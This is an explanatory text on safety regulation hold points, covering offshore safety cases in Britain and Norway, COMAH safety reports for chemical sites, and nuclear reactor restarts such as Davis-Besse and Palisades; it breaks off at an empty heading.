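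Interrupted tests can also go unnoticed. Fingrid, the Finnish grid operator, cut short a test of Olkiluoto 3's response to a grid fault, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The test records should show either that such a test was repeated or why the partial result was accepted.

Almost every plant starts with open items, meaning known defects that the company will fix later. The IAEA accepts this if the company is required to clear them before or during the next stage. Flamanville 3 started with longer deadlines. EDF has until the end of the fourth operating cycle to replace the bodies of two safety valves, after irregularities in its supply chain. It has until the first ten-yearly inspection to replace a set of heat exchangers that performed worse than expected. It must also report by 31 December 2026 on a device to limit fluctuations in the flow of water into the core, a problem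 found in earlier EPRs.

A company can reduce the risk from an open item by limiting what the plant does until it is resolved. ASNR's *CODEP-DCN-2025-028804* (2025) concerns EDF's request to remove one such limit, an 80% cap on the reactor's power imposed in connection with coolant temperature control. Without such a limit, the argument for waiting depends entirely on EDF's analysis of the defect.

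The clearest warning sign is an item that reappears on successive lists with a later deadline and the same justification. The steel lid of Flamanville's reactor vessel contained too much carbon, which can make steel less tough, and in 2018 ASN allowed EDF to use it only until the end of 2024. When the start-up was delayed, ASN moved the deadline to the first refuelling shutdown. EDF scheduled that shutdown to begin on 26 September 2026 and last nearly a year, with thousands of tasks that include replacing the lid, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026).

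## Accepting an offshore installation's safety case

The main hold point in British offshore law comes just before an installation starts operating, which it cannot do until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Some other steps in the installation's life also need acceptance, while others need only a notification.

The table gives the notice required by *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The duty holder is the operator of a production installation, such as an oil platform, or the owner of a non-production installation, such as a mobile drilling rig. HSE and the Secretary of State act jointly as the regulator for oil and gas, and can accept shorter notice.

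| Step | Notice the company must give | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Design notification | Early enough to act on points raised within three months, and before the field development plan | Comment |
| Relocation notification, before a production installation moves | The same | Comment, but the move itself is a material change and needs acceptance |
| Safety case for a production installation | Six months before operation | Must accept |
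| Safety case for a non-production installation | Three months before it moves in British waters to operate there | Must accept |
| Conversion of a non-production installation to production | Three months before operation, after an earlier design notification | Must accept |
| Well operation | 21 days, or 10 for some work from a production installation that involves no drilling | May object, which blocks the work |
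| Combined operation | 21 days | May object, which blocks the work |
| Material change | Three months, or six weeks if it relates to a combined operation | Must accept |
| Thorough review | At least every five years, with a summary within 28 days of finishing | No decision |
| Dismantling a fixed installation | Three months | Must accept |

An objection stops a well operation just as a refusal would, but if the regulator has raised no objection after 21 days, the company can start drilling. An operator that submitted a safety case six months ago and has heard nothing must keep waiting, because it has to submit the case at least six months ahead but the regulator doesn't have to decide within that time.

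The lighter procedure for wells makes sense because a drilling rig already has an accepted safety case, which must cover the major hazards of every operation it can perform. The notification adds details of the particular well and must include a statement, made after considering an independent examiner's reports, that the well's design and barriers suit the conditions. A combined operation involves two or more installations whose work could affect each other's risks, such as a rig drilling alongside a platform.

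### Commenting on a design without accepting it

HSE's *Framework Diagram* sets out a 90-day process for a design notification. A case manager has about two weeks to decide what to examine, and specialists then have until day 68 to inspect the design. The process ends with a letter listing "Potential Assessment Issues", which the operator should address before it submits the safety case.

The regulator probably withholds acceptance because the design is still incomplete. The notification only has to cover what the operator can reasonably address at that time. If the regulator accepted an outline, it would be approving equipment that nobody had yet chosen, and the operator could later cite that approval to defend the finished platform.

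The drawback is that the regulator has the least power early in design, when changes are cheapest. HSE has told its inspectors that low risk depends significantly on the effort put into inherently safer design at the earliest stages. An operator that disagrees with an HSE comment can still build the platform, although it must take the comment into account in its safety case.

Suppose a design places a gas compressor so close to the living quarters that an explosion could wreck the refuge where the crew would gather. An engineer can move the compressor to the other end of the deck while the platform is still a drawing, but once it is at sea, the move may take months of cutting and welding, and every worker will need a bed and a helicopter seat. The operator would probably offer to add a blast wall instead, if the structure can carry the weight, or to reduce the number of people on board.

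The operator can also argue that moving the compressor is no longer reasonably practicable. If the regulator accepts a weaker remedy, the mistake leaves the crew at greater risk. If it does not, the operator pays for a platform that produces nothing.

An independent verifier provides some control in the meantime. Before completing the design, the operator must set up a scheme under which the verifier examines the equipment that could cause or prevent a major accident. The verifier can look at work in progress and recommend repairs, but reports to the operator and cannot stop construction.

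### What acceptance covers

The safety case must demonstrate that the operator has identified all the hazards that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and taken or planned suitable measures to control them. It must also show that the management system, including the arrangements for contractors and audits, is adequate.

For a new production installation, operation begins with the first drilling from it that could release petroleum, or when petroleum first comes on board through a well or pipeline, whichever is earlier. From then on, the operator must follow the procedures in the accepted case that affect safety or the environment. Failing to do so is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison, unless following them would have endangered people and there was no time to revise the case.

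### Deciding whether a change is material

An operator must keep its safety case up to date, but it needs acceptance only for revisions that make a material change. The regulations always count moving a production installation to a new location as a material change, and they exclude well operations. For most other changes, the operator decides for itself whether the revision needs acceptance.

HSE's *Material change to a safety case* (2011) defines a material change as one likely to alter the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case. HSE wrote this guidance for the previous regulations, but the guidance to the 2015 regulations uses much the same test. Some changes affect major accident risks directly, such as new technology or a larger stock of oil and gas on board. Others affect them indirectly, such as a new owner with a different management system, a major change of contractor,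 or use of the installation beyond its design life.

The trade body Offshore Energies UK has published further examples for production installations in its *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*. Each example has a default answer on a five-point scale from "Yes" to "No", followed by factors that could alter the answer. The middle of the scale is "Possible", so an operator may still need to consult HSE.

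In two invented examples, an operator has to replace a corroded oil separator that holds 20 tonnes. The safety case assumes that a fire fed by the separator would burn one tonne a minute and so last 20 minutes. The wall protecting the crew's refuge can withstand 60 minutes of fire.

If the operator installs an identical separator in the same place, those figures stay the same. The change is not material, provided the work itself creates no new major hazard, such as lifting the vessel over live gas pipes. The operator can go ahead under its own procedures.

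If the operator installs a 40-tonne separator instead, the fire could last 40 minutes. The wall would still hold, but the change is material. HSE treats a change as material if it merits reappraising how the operator controls the risk, even if the reappraisal finds that nothing needs adjusting. The operator must submit the revised safety case three months ahead and wait for acceptance.

HSE can challenge an operator's view that a change is not material, but only if it knows about the change. An operator in a hurry has an incentive to classify a borderline change as not material, because a material change requires at least three months' notice unless the regulator agrees to less.

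### How small changes escape review

Suppose the operator keeps the 20-tonne separator but makes five modifications over several years, each adding four tonnes of oil that could feed the same fire. An engineer compares each modification with the platform as it was just before, finds that the fire would last only four minutes longer, and calls the change minor. After the fifth, the fire could last 40 minutes, as it would with the larger separator, but the regulator has not accepted any of the changes. The operator could have avoided this by comparing each modification with the last accepted safety case.

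Real changes are harder to add up because they affect different things. HSE's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019) mentions temporary repairs with no date for a permanent fix, safety devices overridden for long periods, and changes in the number of people on board. Disabling one detector may be harmless until a temporary repair next to it fails.

A later material change may not expose the problem. According to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, the regulator assesses only the parts of the safety case that cover the change, and accepting them does not restart the five-year period for a full review. The 2011 guidance allows HSE to consider the effect on other parts.

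The main remedy is the thorough review, in which the operator re-examines the basic assumptions of the whole safety case. HSE expects the review team to consider the cumulative effect of past changes, including those the operator judged not to be material. The team should include people who do not maintain the safety case, and it should consult the workforce's safety representatives.

The regulator acknowledges the summary of the review and may inspect how the operator carried out the work, but it does not assess or accept the review itself. A careless operator could therefore overlook the same problem when it makes changes and again when it reviews them.

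If the regulator suspects that something is wrong, it can order an immediate thorough review. HSE says it is most likely to do this if the safety case may not match the installation or the way the operator manages it. The regulator can also direct the operator to revise the case, with reasons and at least 28 days to do so. If it does not accept the revision, it can suspend the safety case, and the installation must then stop operating. The operator can appeal to the Secretary of State, but the suspension remains in force during the appeal.

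### Dismantling and new uses

The operator needs acceptance again before dismantling a fixed installation, because a safety case for running an intact platform does not show that workers can safely cut it up. Before then, the operator may make several late changes, such as removing equipment or plugging wells. It has to judge whether each change is material, except for well operations, which have their own notifications.

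Since 6 April 2026 the regime has also covered offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production. HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production* explains that companies in these industries must have safety cases and emergency arrangements and submit notifications. HSE supported the extension because both activities could significantly harm people or the environment.

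The stages are largely the same as for oil and gas, although HSE regulates the new activities without the Secretary of State. The design notification is no longer tied to a field development plan, but the operator must still send it early enough to act on any comments made in the following three months. An operator that wants to inject carbon dioxide from an old gas platform will almost certainly be making a material change, because the original safety case covered a different substance with different hazards.

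### Consent in Norway

Norway's regulator consents to specified activities instead of accepting a safety case. Companies need consent to put a new installation into use, and later to rebuild it substantially, keep it beyond its planned lifetime or remove it. They also need consent for exploration drilling, whereas a British company would only have to notify the regulator. The Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), as the Norwegian regulator was then called, gave 84 consents in 2017.

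A Norwegian consent means the regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), trusts that the company can carry out the activity within the rules. Norway's national auditor, the Office of the Auditor General (2019), explained in an investigation of the PSA that a consent is "not a guarantee or approval". The company decides to begin the activity, and the PSA checks that it had reasonable grounds for the decision, using the application as well as earlier inspections and meetings.

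The Norwegian list leaves less room for argument in some cases. An operator in Norway must ask for consent to run a platform beyond its planned lifetime, whereas a British operator has to recognise the extension as a material change. Acceptance in Britain, however, gives the regulator a single document against which to check the operator's later conduct.

The PSA issues owners of mobile rigs an acknowledgement of compliance, a form of prequalification. An operator can then rely on it when applying for consent to use the rig, so the PSA does not have to review the whole rig for every job. An accepted safety case serves much the same purpose in Britain.

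### Goliat: consent before the work was finished

Goliat is a floating oil platform in the Barents Sea, off northern Norway. The Italian company Eni operated it and owned 65% of the field, and the Norwegian company Equinor, then called Statoil, owned the rest. The designers enclosed the processing equipment to protect it from the cold, so leaking gas could build up faster than on an open platform. This made it especially important to control ignition sources, such as sparks from electric motors.

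The PSA followed the project from the start. In 2014 it advised Eni to reconsider moving the unfinished platform from the shipyard in South Korea. Eni was not obliged to follow this advice, but it did, and kept the platform in the yard for further work.

Eni applied for consent on 13 February 2015, the day the platform finally left the yard, still unfinished. The workforce's safety representatives attached a warning that Eni had recorded some unfinished tasks as complete. In June, PSA inspectors found the same problem in crane and lifting work. In September they concluded that Eni did not know how much electrical work remained and did not have control of all ignition sources.

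In December the PSA asked Eni to document that all safety systems worked and, unusually, asked Equinor to assess whether the platform was ready. The PSA gave consent on 19 January 2016, before Equinor had finished its assessment. The conditions were that Eni complete its planned work, that the partners act on Equinor's findings, and that Eni confirm in writing that the platform was ready.

Equinor's report of 12 February found that much work remained and that Eni still did not have a full overview of it. The PSA did not ask for the report or check whether Eni had met the conditions. On 11 March, Eni and Equinor each wrote to tell the PSA that the platform was ready, and production began the next day.

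A gas leak stopped production on 17 April, the day before the official opening. OE Digital's *PSA audits Goliat facility* (2017) reported seven hydrocarbon leaks during 2016. In August that year, the platform lost its power supply from land, the emergency generator failed, and Eni evacuated some of the crew.

In September 2017, during a planned production stop, PSA inspectors again found that Eni did not have sufficient control of ignition sources, although the consent had required it. The PSA barred Eni from restarting until it had surveyed the electric motors and reduced the risk. This time PSA inspectors checked the work on board before production resumed in December.

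The Office of the Auditor General called the PSA's failure to verify the work before giving consent "very reprehensible", the third most severe of its four grades of criticism. According to newsinenglish.no's *Auditor slams oil safety regulator* (2019), the PSA's director replied that Goliat had been "the most demanding project" to regulate in recent years and was not representative. The auditor had chosen cases that needed particular attention, so they cannot show how often Norwegian consents go wrong. But the PSA had also supervised these cases more closely than usual, which makes it harder to blame the failure on a lack of attention.

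Eni, Equinor and the safety representatives all told the auditor that the consent was appropriate given what they knew at the time. The evidence for this is weak, because the PSA already knew that Eni's records were unreliable and could have checked the platform itself. Between the manufacturing phase and the start of production, PSA inspections that included physical checks found an average of three breaches each, compared with 0.5 for those that relied on documents and interviews. Inspectors may have made physical checks where they already expected trouble, but the difference is large.

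Problems continued after Vår Energi took over as operator. A September 2019 audit found no new breaches, but some earlier ones remained open, according to *Vår Energi Goliat management of emergency preparedness logistics and employee participation* by Havtil, as the PSA is now called. In 2022 Havtil found serious breaches in the management of the flexible pipes that connect the platform to the seabed. Its *Vår Energi AS Goliat barriers for structures maritime systems risers and subsea* includes an order for an independent investigation of damage to one of the pipes.

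A British regulator could make a similar mistake. An operator submits its safety case at least six months before operation, when workers may still be finishing the platform. It has to state only that its list of safety-critical equipment and the maintenance scheme "are or will be suitable". The regulations do not require a second acceptance immediately before oil comes on board. Unless inspectors check the finished equipment, the regulator depends on the operator's word that the platform matches the safety case.

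## Safety reports before a chemical site is built and operated

Large chemical sites in Britain face a weaker rule than offshore installations. The operator must send the regulator a safety report and wait for its conclusions, but the law does not require those conclusions to be favourable.

This rule is part of the COMAH regulations and covers upper-tier sites, whose stock of dangerous substances reaches the higher of two thresholds. A site that reaches only the lower threshold needs a written accident prevention policy but no safety report. HSE enforces the regulations jointly with the environmental regulator for England, Scotland or Wales, and ONR takes HSE's place at nuclear sites.

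Part 3 of the regulations, *Safety Reports for Upper Tier Establishments*, requires the operator to demonstrate that it has a working system for managing safety, and that it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them. The operator must also show that it has allowed for safety in the plant's design, construction, operation and maintenance, and that it has prepared an emergency plan. The report must contain enough information for decisions about new development nearby.

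### What each report can contain

At a new site, regulation 9 requires the operator to send a report and then wait at each of three stages: before construction, before operation and before any modification that changes the inventory of dangerous substances. The operator must send each report a "reasonable period" ahead, which the regulation does not define in months. A later report need not repeat information from an earlier one that is still valid.

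HSE's *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Safety Report Assessment*, part of a manual for its assessors, describes the engineering evidence to expect at each stage.

| Report | State of the project | What the operator can show |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-construction | The concept and main specifications exist, but not the detailed engineering | Why it chose this design, what major accidents could happen, and which design codes and safety measures it will use |
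| Pre-operation | The plant is finished or nearly finished | What changed since the first report, how workers will commission the plant safely, and what work is still outstanding |
| Modification | The site exists, but the change is still on paper | How the change affects the hazards, and how the new layout limits them |

Layout is especially important in the pre-construction report because engineers can still change it. They can place a pressure vessel so that its fragments would fly away from other equipment if it burst, and leave enough room to remove heavy machinery without lifting it over live plant.

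Britton's *The Regulators Approach to Assessing COMAH Safety Reports* set out HSE's plans for the first version of COMAH, which took effect in 1999. Under these plans, a company that had not yet settled the details of a safety measure could describe the principles it would follow. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999* accordingly required a pre-construction report to contain only the information relevant to that stage. The 2015 regulations set the same minimum content for every safety report, but HSE still recognises in its manual that a report's timing limits what assessors can see. For a site that opens in phases over several years, such as an underground gas store, HSE suggests a rolling series of reports.

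### Conclusions are not a licence

Read literally, regulation 9 lets an operator proceed even if the regulator's conclusions are highly critical, so the regulator needs a separate power to keep the plant shut. Regulation 23 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* requires the regulator to prohibit operation if the operator's measures against major accidents are "seriously deficient". The regulator may also prohibit operation if the operator has not sent a required document on time. The notice must give reasons and can cover the whole site or a single storage tank. The operator can appeal to an employment tribunal, but the prohibition stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it.

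Regulation 23 lets HSE forbid operating a plant or bringing it into operation, but not building it, even if HSE finds a serious flaw in a pre-construction report.

If HSE criticises a safety report but does not prohibit operation, the operator can go ahead but is still responsible for correcting the faults. For example, a company can start operating even if HSE concludes that it has underestimated how far a fire could spread, provided HSE does not consider its measures seriously deficient. The company still has a general duty to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. HSE can enforce that duty through inspections or an improvement notice, which orders a company to correct a breach by a deadline. According to Britton, the assessors' recommendations feed into a five-year inspection plan. The operator may therefore have to act on the criticism eventually, but the dangerous substances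 could be on site long before it does.

HSE also distinguishes between gaps in the report and failings in the plant's safety measures. Leaving out the design standards for the main vessels is a "significant omission", which the operator may be able to correct by adding a few pages. If the operator has no programme for inspecting and maintaining those vessels, that is potentially a serious deficiency in the safety measures.

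Britton expected inspectors to gather first-hand evidence on site before they prohibited anything. They cannot do this for a plant that has not been built, so the power to prohibit is probably hardest to use when changing the design would cost least.

### Hazardous substances consent

The company also needs hazardous substances consent, a planning permission to keep a significant quantity of a dangerous substance at a particular place. Lower-tier sites need it too. The hazardous substances authority, usually the local council, decides whether to grant consent, according to HSE's *Understanding COMAH*, a guide to the 1999 regulations for companies new to them. HSE only advises on the risk to people nearby, and aims to do so within 13 weeks of accepting a complete application, or 26 weeks in some non-standard cases.

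HSE also draws a map with three risk zones around the site. If the council grants consent, it must consult HSE about later building proposals inside the mapped area. Consent for a gas store may therefore make it harder to build a school next door.

The council decides whether the substance should be allowed at that location, while the COMAH regulator examines how the company will control it. A council can refuse a well-designed plant because too many people live nearby, or grant consent for a remote site whose operator later receives critical conclusions or a prohibition from the regulator.

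HSE recommends applying for consent while preparing the COMAH documents, which saves time. But the application must show where on the site the company will keep each substance, so a company that applies before studying the hazards may commit itself to a layout too early.

### An aerosol factory from first meeting to first operation

In an invented example, a company plans a factory that fills aerosol cans. It will hold up to 100 tonnes of liquefied butane as propellant and 300 tonnes of finished aerosols, counting only the contents of the cans. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* set the upper threshold at 200 tonnes for liquefied flammable gas and 500 tonnes for aerosols containing flammable gas.

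Neither stock reaches its own threshold, but the company must add substances with similar hazards together as fractions:

100/200 + 300/500 = 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1

A total of 1 or more makes the site upper-tier. The company has to use the largest quantities it will hold at any one time, even if its average stock is lower.

The timeline below is also invented, but it follows the notice periods that HSE has suggested. It assumes that construction takes 14 months.

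| Month | What happens | What the company still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company meets the regulators while the layout is still open | Build, or store the substances |
| 3 | It applies for hazardous substances consent and ordinary planning permission | Build, or store the substances |
| 4 | It sends a formal notification and the pre-construction report | Build, or store the substances |
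| 8 | It receives the regulator's conclusions and the council's permissions | Operate |
| 9 | Construction starts | Operate |
| 18 | It sends the pre-operation report | Operate |
| 23 | It receives the second conclusions; the on-site emergency plan is ready, and the council has the information for its off-site plan | Nothing further under regulation 9 |
| 24 | Operation starts | |

The second wait delays the opening only if it lasts longer than the remaining construction. If the company sent the pre-operation report in month 22 and the regulator again took five months, the finished factory would stand idle until month 27. Sending it in month 18 avoids that delay, but the company then has to describe a factory that workers are still building.

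The company also needs to settle when "operation" starts. HSE's guide defines the start as the moment the site's inventory first reaches the threshold, whereas Britton described it as the first use of hazardous substances in the installation. A company that wants to test its filling line with a few tonnes of butane should agree with HSE beforehand whether the test counts as operation.

### When an existing site becomes upper-tier

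Now suppose the factory already exists, with 100 tonnes of butane and 200 tonnes of aerosols. Its total is 0.9, so it is a lower-tier site. A large order would add 100 tonnes of aerosols and raise the total to 1.1. The company has spare warehouse space, so it does not need to build anything.

A site that becomes upper-tier by changing its own inventory counts as a new establishment, so the company must wait for the regulator's conclusions before it takes in the extra stock. It also needs hazardous substances consent if its existing consent does not cover the larger quantity. Because the change involves no building work, a warehouse manager could cross the threshold by accident. A limit in the stock-control system would help prevent this.

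A site can also become upper-tier without changing anything, for example when a substance is reclassified as more dangerous. The operator then has two years to send its safety report and can keep operating in the meantime. The hazard may be the same as at a site that expanded, but it is already present, and making the operator wait would mean closing a working business.

The rules are less clear for sites that were already upper-tier before the 2015 regulations began. Regulation 9's waiting requirements apply to new establishments. Regulation 10 requires other operators to revise their reports and send the revisions before making a modification that could significantly affect major accident hazards, but it does not expressly require them to wait for conclusions.

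HSE aims to respond to a revised report within four months, or six if the changes are more significant. An operator that goes ahead before HSE responds may have to alter equipment it has just installed. Britton therefore recommended talking to the regulator early.

### How Irish inspectors assess a report

Ireland and Britain both based their rules on *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), but Irish inspectors treat their conclusions on a safety report much more like a licence. Under the Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017), an operator cannot build, operate or raise its stock to the upper tier without "a positive conclusion and permission".

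Under the Health and Safety Authority's timetable, the operator must send its report at least four months before the step in question. Inspectors have four months to assess it. If they find gaps, the operator gets one chance to fill them, normally within a month, and the inspectors then have two more months to decide. If the report is still seriously deficient after those seven months, the authority rejects it and the operator must start again with a new one.

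The Health and Safety Authority expects a pre-operation report to describe the arrangements and conditions that will be in place when operation begins. The report should therefore differ little from the one for the working site. If it describes the operating arrangements wrongly, the operator must correct it before operation begins.

Inspectors grade each criterion by how serious a failure to meet it would be. They can reject a report solely because it does not show that the company considered safety at the design stage or in its plans for operation. Failing to show this for the construction stage counts, on its own, only as an omission. That seems lenient for a pre-operation report, since a plant is most likely to depart from its design during construction, although the authority does test the operator's claims in later inspections.

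### Common failures

A company may fix the layout before it writes its pre-construction report, then use the report to justify a layout it doesn't intend to change. At the aerosol factory, the company might put the butane tank beside the warehouse to shorten the pipes. Burning aerosol cans can burst and fly, so a warehouse fire could spread to the tank. An assessor should be suspicious if the report mentions no rejected layouts, or if the company ordered the tank before it studied the hazards.

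Another failure is to begin construction early. Regulation 9 does not define the start of construction, and a contractor under pressure may describe the tank's foundations as site preparation. Starting too soon is an offence, but prosecution does not change the position of foundations already laid. The operator should agree in writing with the regulator which work can go ahead. Inspectors can check for an early start by comparing the date of the conclusions with concrete delivery records.

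The pre-operation report may also repeat the design intent without giving evidence of what the contractor built. Typical signs are safety measures described in the future tense, passages copied from the first report, and drawings marked "for construction" instead of "as built". Better evidence includes pressure test certificates, weld inspection records and a list of design changes with the reason for each.

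HSE also wants large projects to explain how they will deal with minor faults left over at handover. For example, pipework can weaken in service if nobody finishes painting it.

An operator that sends its report six months before opening cannot have all this evidence yet. It can list what is missing and when each item will follow, and the regulator can inspect the finished plant before the first full delivery.

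## Permission to restart a reactor

Any reactor restart can be a hold point. The regulator's concerns depend on why the reactor stopped and for how long. After a planned outage of a few weeks, the main question is what the maintenance crews found. After a safety failure, the regulator also has to judge whether the company that allowed it has changed. If the reactor has stood idle for years, its equipment may have deteriorated, its operators may have left, and the rules may have changed.

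### After a planned outage

British nuclear power stations shut down at set intervals so that workers can inspect equipment they cannot reach while the reactor is running. Sizewell B, the country's only pressurised-water reactor, shuts down about every 18 months and refuels at the same time. The older gas-cooled reactors shut down about every three years. Licence condition 30 requires each shutdown to follow the plant's maintenance schedule, although ONR can agree to a longer operating period. ONR can also require a plant to get its consent before restarting, and it does so for power reactors.

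Before consenting, inspectors check that the company has done all the scheduled work and dealt with what it found. Under condition 28, the person in charge of each inspection or test must sign a report and immediately raise anything that may affect safety. ONR's specialists sample the results, concentrating on parts whose failure would be most serious, such as the pressure vessel, the steam generators and, in gas-cooled reactors, the graphite core. If engineers find a crack, the company must repair it or show that it will not grow to a dangerous size before the next shutdown. Inspectors also look at modifications made during the outage and the company's review of its readiness to restart.

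Much of this evidence arrives in the last days of the outage, when waiting is expensive. If Sizewell B sold its 1,200 megawatts at £80 per megawatt-hour, each idle day would cost about £2.3 million in lost sales. ONR therefore follows the work as it happens instead of waiting for a finished file.

Condition 30 covers only shutdowns required by the maintenance schedule. If a fault shuts the reactor down automatically, the company can normally restart it under its own procedures. If ONR orders a shutdown under condition 31, the company always needs consent to restart.

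In the United States, the company normally decides when to restart and does not need the NRC's approval. Its operating licence stays in force during the outage, and its technical specifications list the equipment that must be working before the reactor moves to each operating mode. NRC inspectors examine every refuelling outage and any other outage that reaches cold shutdown, and they can raise objections. The NRC's *Refueling and Other Outage Activities* (2022) budgets about 71 hours for this inspection work at a site with one reactor.

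The British approach produces a recorded decision for every restart, while under the American one a sound plant never has to wait for approval. Accidents caused by a bad restart are too rare to show which approach is safer.

### After a safety failure: Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of pressurised-water reactors to look for cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to finish by the end of the year. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but then accepted the owner's proposal to keep it running until February 2002.

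The plant shut down for refuelling on 16 February. Workers found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a cavity through the carbon steel of the lid near one nozzle. Only the stainless steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, still held back the coolant.

On 13 March the NRC sent the company, FirstEnergy, a confirmatory action letter, which records what a company has agreed to do. According to the Federal Register (2004), FirstEnergy agreed that it needed NRC approval to restart. The hold point therefore began as a commitment by the company, much like a derived power in Britain, although the NRC could have issued a binding order if FirstEnergy had refused. The letter contained six sets of commitments, and the NRC revised it in May to allow for replacing the lid.

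From May 2002 a special NRC panel oversaw the plant. The NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023) contains the current version of the procedure for such panels. A panel includes managers from the regional office and headquarters, and usually the plant's senior resident inspector. It draws up a restart checklist, which the head of the regional office approves. For each item, the checklist records the root cause, the company's remedy and the inspection report that supports closing the item.

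The checklist can include problems that had nothing to do with the shutdown. The NRC grades problems by risk as green, white, yellow or red, and anything white or worse qualifies for the list. At Davis-Besse, the long outage exposed other defects, including emergency pumps that debris could have damaged in an accident.

The panel must also examine the company's safety culture. The company hires outsiders to assess it, and the NRC reviews their work and may carry out its own assessment. Safety culture is harder to judge than a repair such as a new lid, which can be pressure-tested. It takes time to see whether managers listen to engineers as promised, and some of the evidence comes only after the restart.

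Once the company has finished the work, the panel holds a public meeting near the site and makes a written recommendation. The head of the regional office normally decides, with the agreement of two senior officials at headquarters. If the commissioners ordered the shutdown, they may have to approve the restart themselves.

The Davis-Besse panel recommended restart on 26 February 2004. In *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, the panel's chairman, Grobe (2004), also asked for a legally binding order requiring FirstEnergy to pay for annual outside assessments of how it ran the plant. The NRC (2004) approved the restart and issued the order on 8 March, just over two years after the shutdown.

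FirstEnergy had to interrupt the start-up to repair valves before the reactor went critical again on 26 March. The NRC's *Morning Report for March 26, 2004* (2004) records that inspectors were watching around the clock and would continue until the plant was running routinely at full power. Under the present procedure, a panel normally stays in place for three to six months after a restart.

The procedure also takes up the regulator's staff time. The NRC warns its managers that a panel can draw inspectors away from other plants. It also tells inspectors at the company's other reactors to watch for neglected maintenance, in case the company is diverting money to the shut-down reactor.

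### After closure: Palisades

Palisades, on the Michigan shore of Lake Michigan, has a single reactor from 1971. Its owner, Entergy, closed it on 20 May 2022 and sold it to Holtec, which was to dismantle it. Entergy certified that it had permanently stopped operating the reactor and had removed the fuel from it. Once the NRC had put those certificates on file, the licence no longer allowed anyone to run the reactor or load fuel into it. But the licence remained valid, with an expiry date of March 2031.

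Holtec soon changed its plans and in early 2023 proposed a way to restart the plant. The NRC had no regulation on how to reverse a closure. In 2021 it had turned down a request to write one, saying it could consider such cases under its existing rules.

The NRC's *Palisades Energy, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant; Exemption* (2025) allowed Holtec to withdraw the closure certificates. The agency reasoned that the certificates served mainly to announce a company's plans and to mark the date on which inspections, fees and emergency arrangements changed. It found no sign that the rule was meant to make closure irreversible.

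Holtec also needed five other approvals, which the NRC issued with the exemption on 24 July 2025. These transferred the licence to an operating company, restored the plant's technical specifications, administrative controls and emergency plan, and accepted a new analysis of a broken steam pipe. They took effect on 25 August. The NRC (2025) explained that Holtec could now load fuel but had to meet further requirements before starting the reactor.

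Environmental groups challenged the licence changes and the environmental assessment, mostly without success, according to RadWaste & Materials Monitor. One of them, Beyond Nuclear, accused the NRC of colluding with Holtec.

#### A panel with a different job

The NRC set up a restart panel for Palisades, but it wrote its general procedure for restarting closed plants while work at Palisades was under way. That procedure, *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program for Restart of Reactor Facilities* (2025), took effect in April 2025, when inspectors had already been examining the Palisades restart for about a year.

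Unlike the procedure for plants like Davis-Besse, this one does not provide for a restart authorisation letter. The licence approvals restore the company's right to operate, and it may then write to say that it is ready. The NRC must complete its inspections before the restart, and the panel gives its assessment to two senior officials, who decide whether "any NRC action is warranted".

From August 2025 the NRC supervised Palisades under its normal programme for operating reactors, as if the plant were in a very long outage. A panel member said inspectors had spent more than 5,400 hours on direct inspection by March 2026 (*RIC session addresses reactor restarts*, Nuclear News, 2026). That is about 76 times the budget for a routine outage at a one-reactor site.

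#### Steam generators and welds

The most serious known damage was in the two steam generators. In each one, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water escapes into the steam system. Inspections in 2024 found signs of corrosion cracking in more than a thousand tubes.

Holtec proposed to insert sleeves, short lengths of new tube that bridge the damaged sections. It applied in February 2025, and the NRC approved the method on 30 October after two rounds of questions. These dates come from the NRC's web page *Palisades Nuclear Plant*, which lists each application. Holtec also made several requests about repairs to welds and to the fittings in the reactor vessel's lid, and was still filing new ones in February 2026. The July 2025 approvals had formally restored the plant's licence before all the repair methods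 were settled.

Holtec completed the last major project in early summer 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026).

#### The tilted fuel assembly

Fuel loading began on 30 August 2026. On 21 September Holtec announced that it had stopped loading because a fuel assembly had tilted after the loading machine released it. The company wanted to move the assembly to the spent fuel pool with custom-made equipment, which required a licence amendment. According to *Plan OK'd to Move Tilted Nuclear Fuel Assembly* (gHale, 2026), the NRC approved the plan in mid-October after confirming that Holtec could do the work safely.

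Holtec had the retrieval machine designed, built and delivered in two weeks, and World Nuclear News' *Tilted fuel assembly retrieved from Palisades plant* (2026) reported on 26 October that the operation was complete. The NRC regained control because the recovery fell outside what the licence allowed, as it had no separate hold point for each assembly.

#### Employees afraid to speak up

On 13 October, the same week it approved the retrieval, the NRC sent Holtec the results of an inspection of the plant's working environment. Inspectors found that most staff felt free to raise safety concerns, but that employees in the supply chain and quality assurance departments hesitated to do so because they feared retaliation. The NRC calls this a "chilled work environment". According to the NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report 05000255/2026010* (2026),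 managers already had information pointing to the problem, but their actions had not fixed it.

The NRC found no violations and remained confident that the problem would not adversely affect the restart. It pointed out that other people independently verify the two departments' work. It asked Holtec to commission an outside evaluation and to send a plan for it within 30 days, but did not make the restart wait for the result.

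That decision is open to question. These departments buy parts for the plant and check the quality of work, so if someone there keeps quiet about a concern, it may be hard for anyone else to discover. The procedure used at Davis-Besse requires the restart checklist to track an outside evaluation of safety culture. On the other hand, Palisades had not shut down because of a safety failure, and the problem did not extend to most of the workforce.

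#### Cold shutdown

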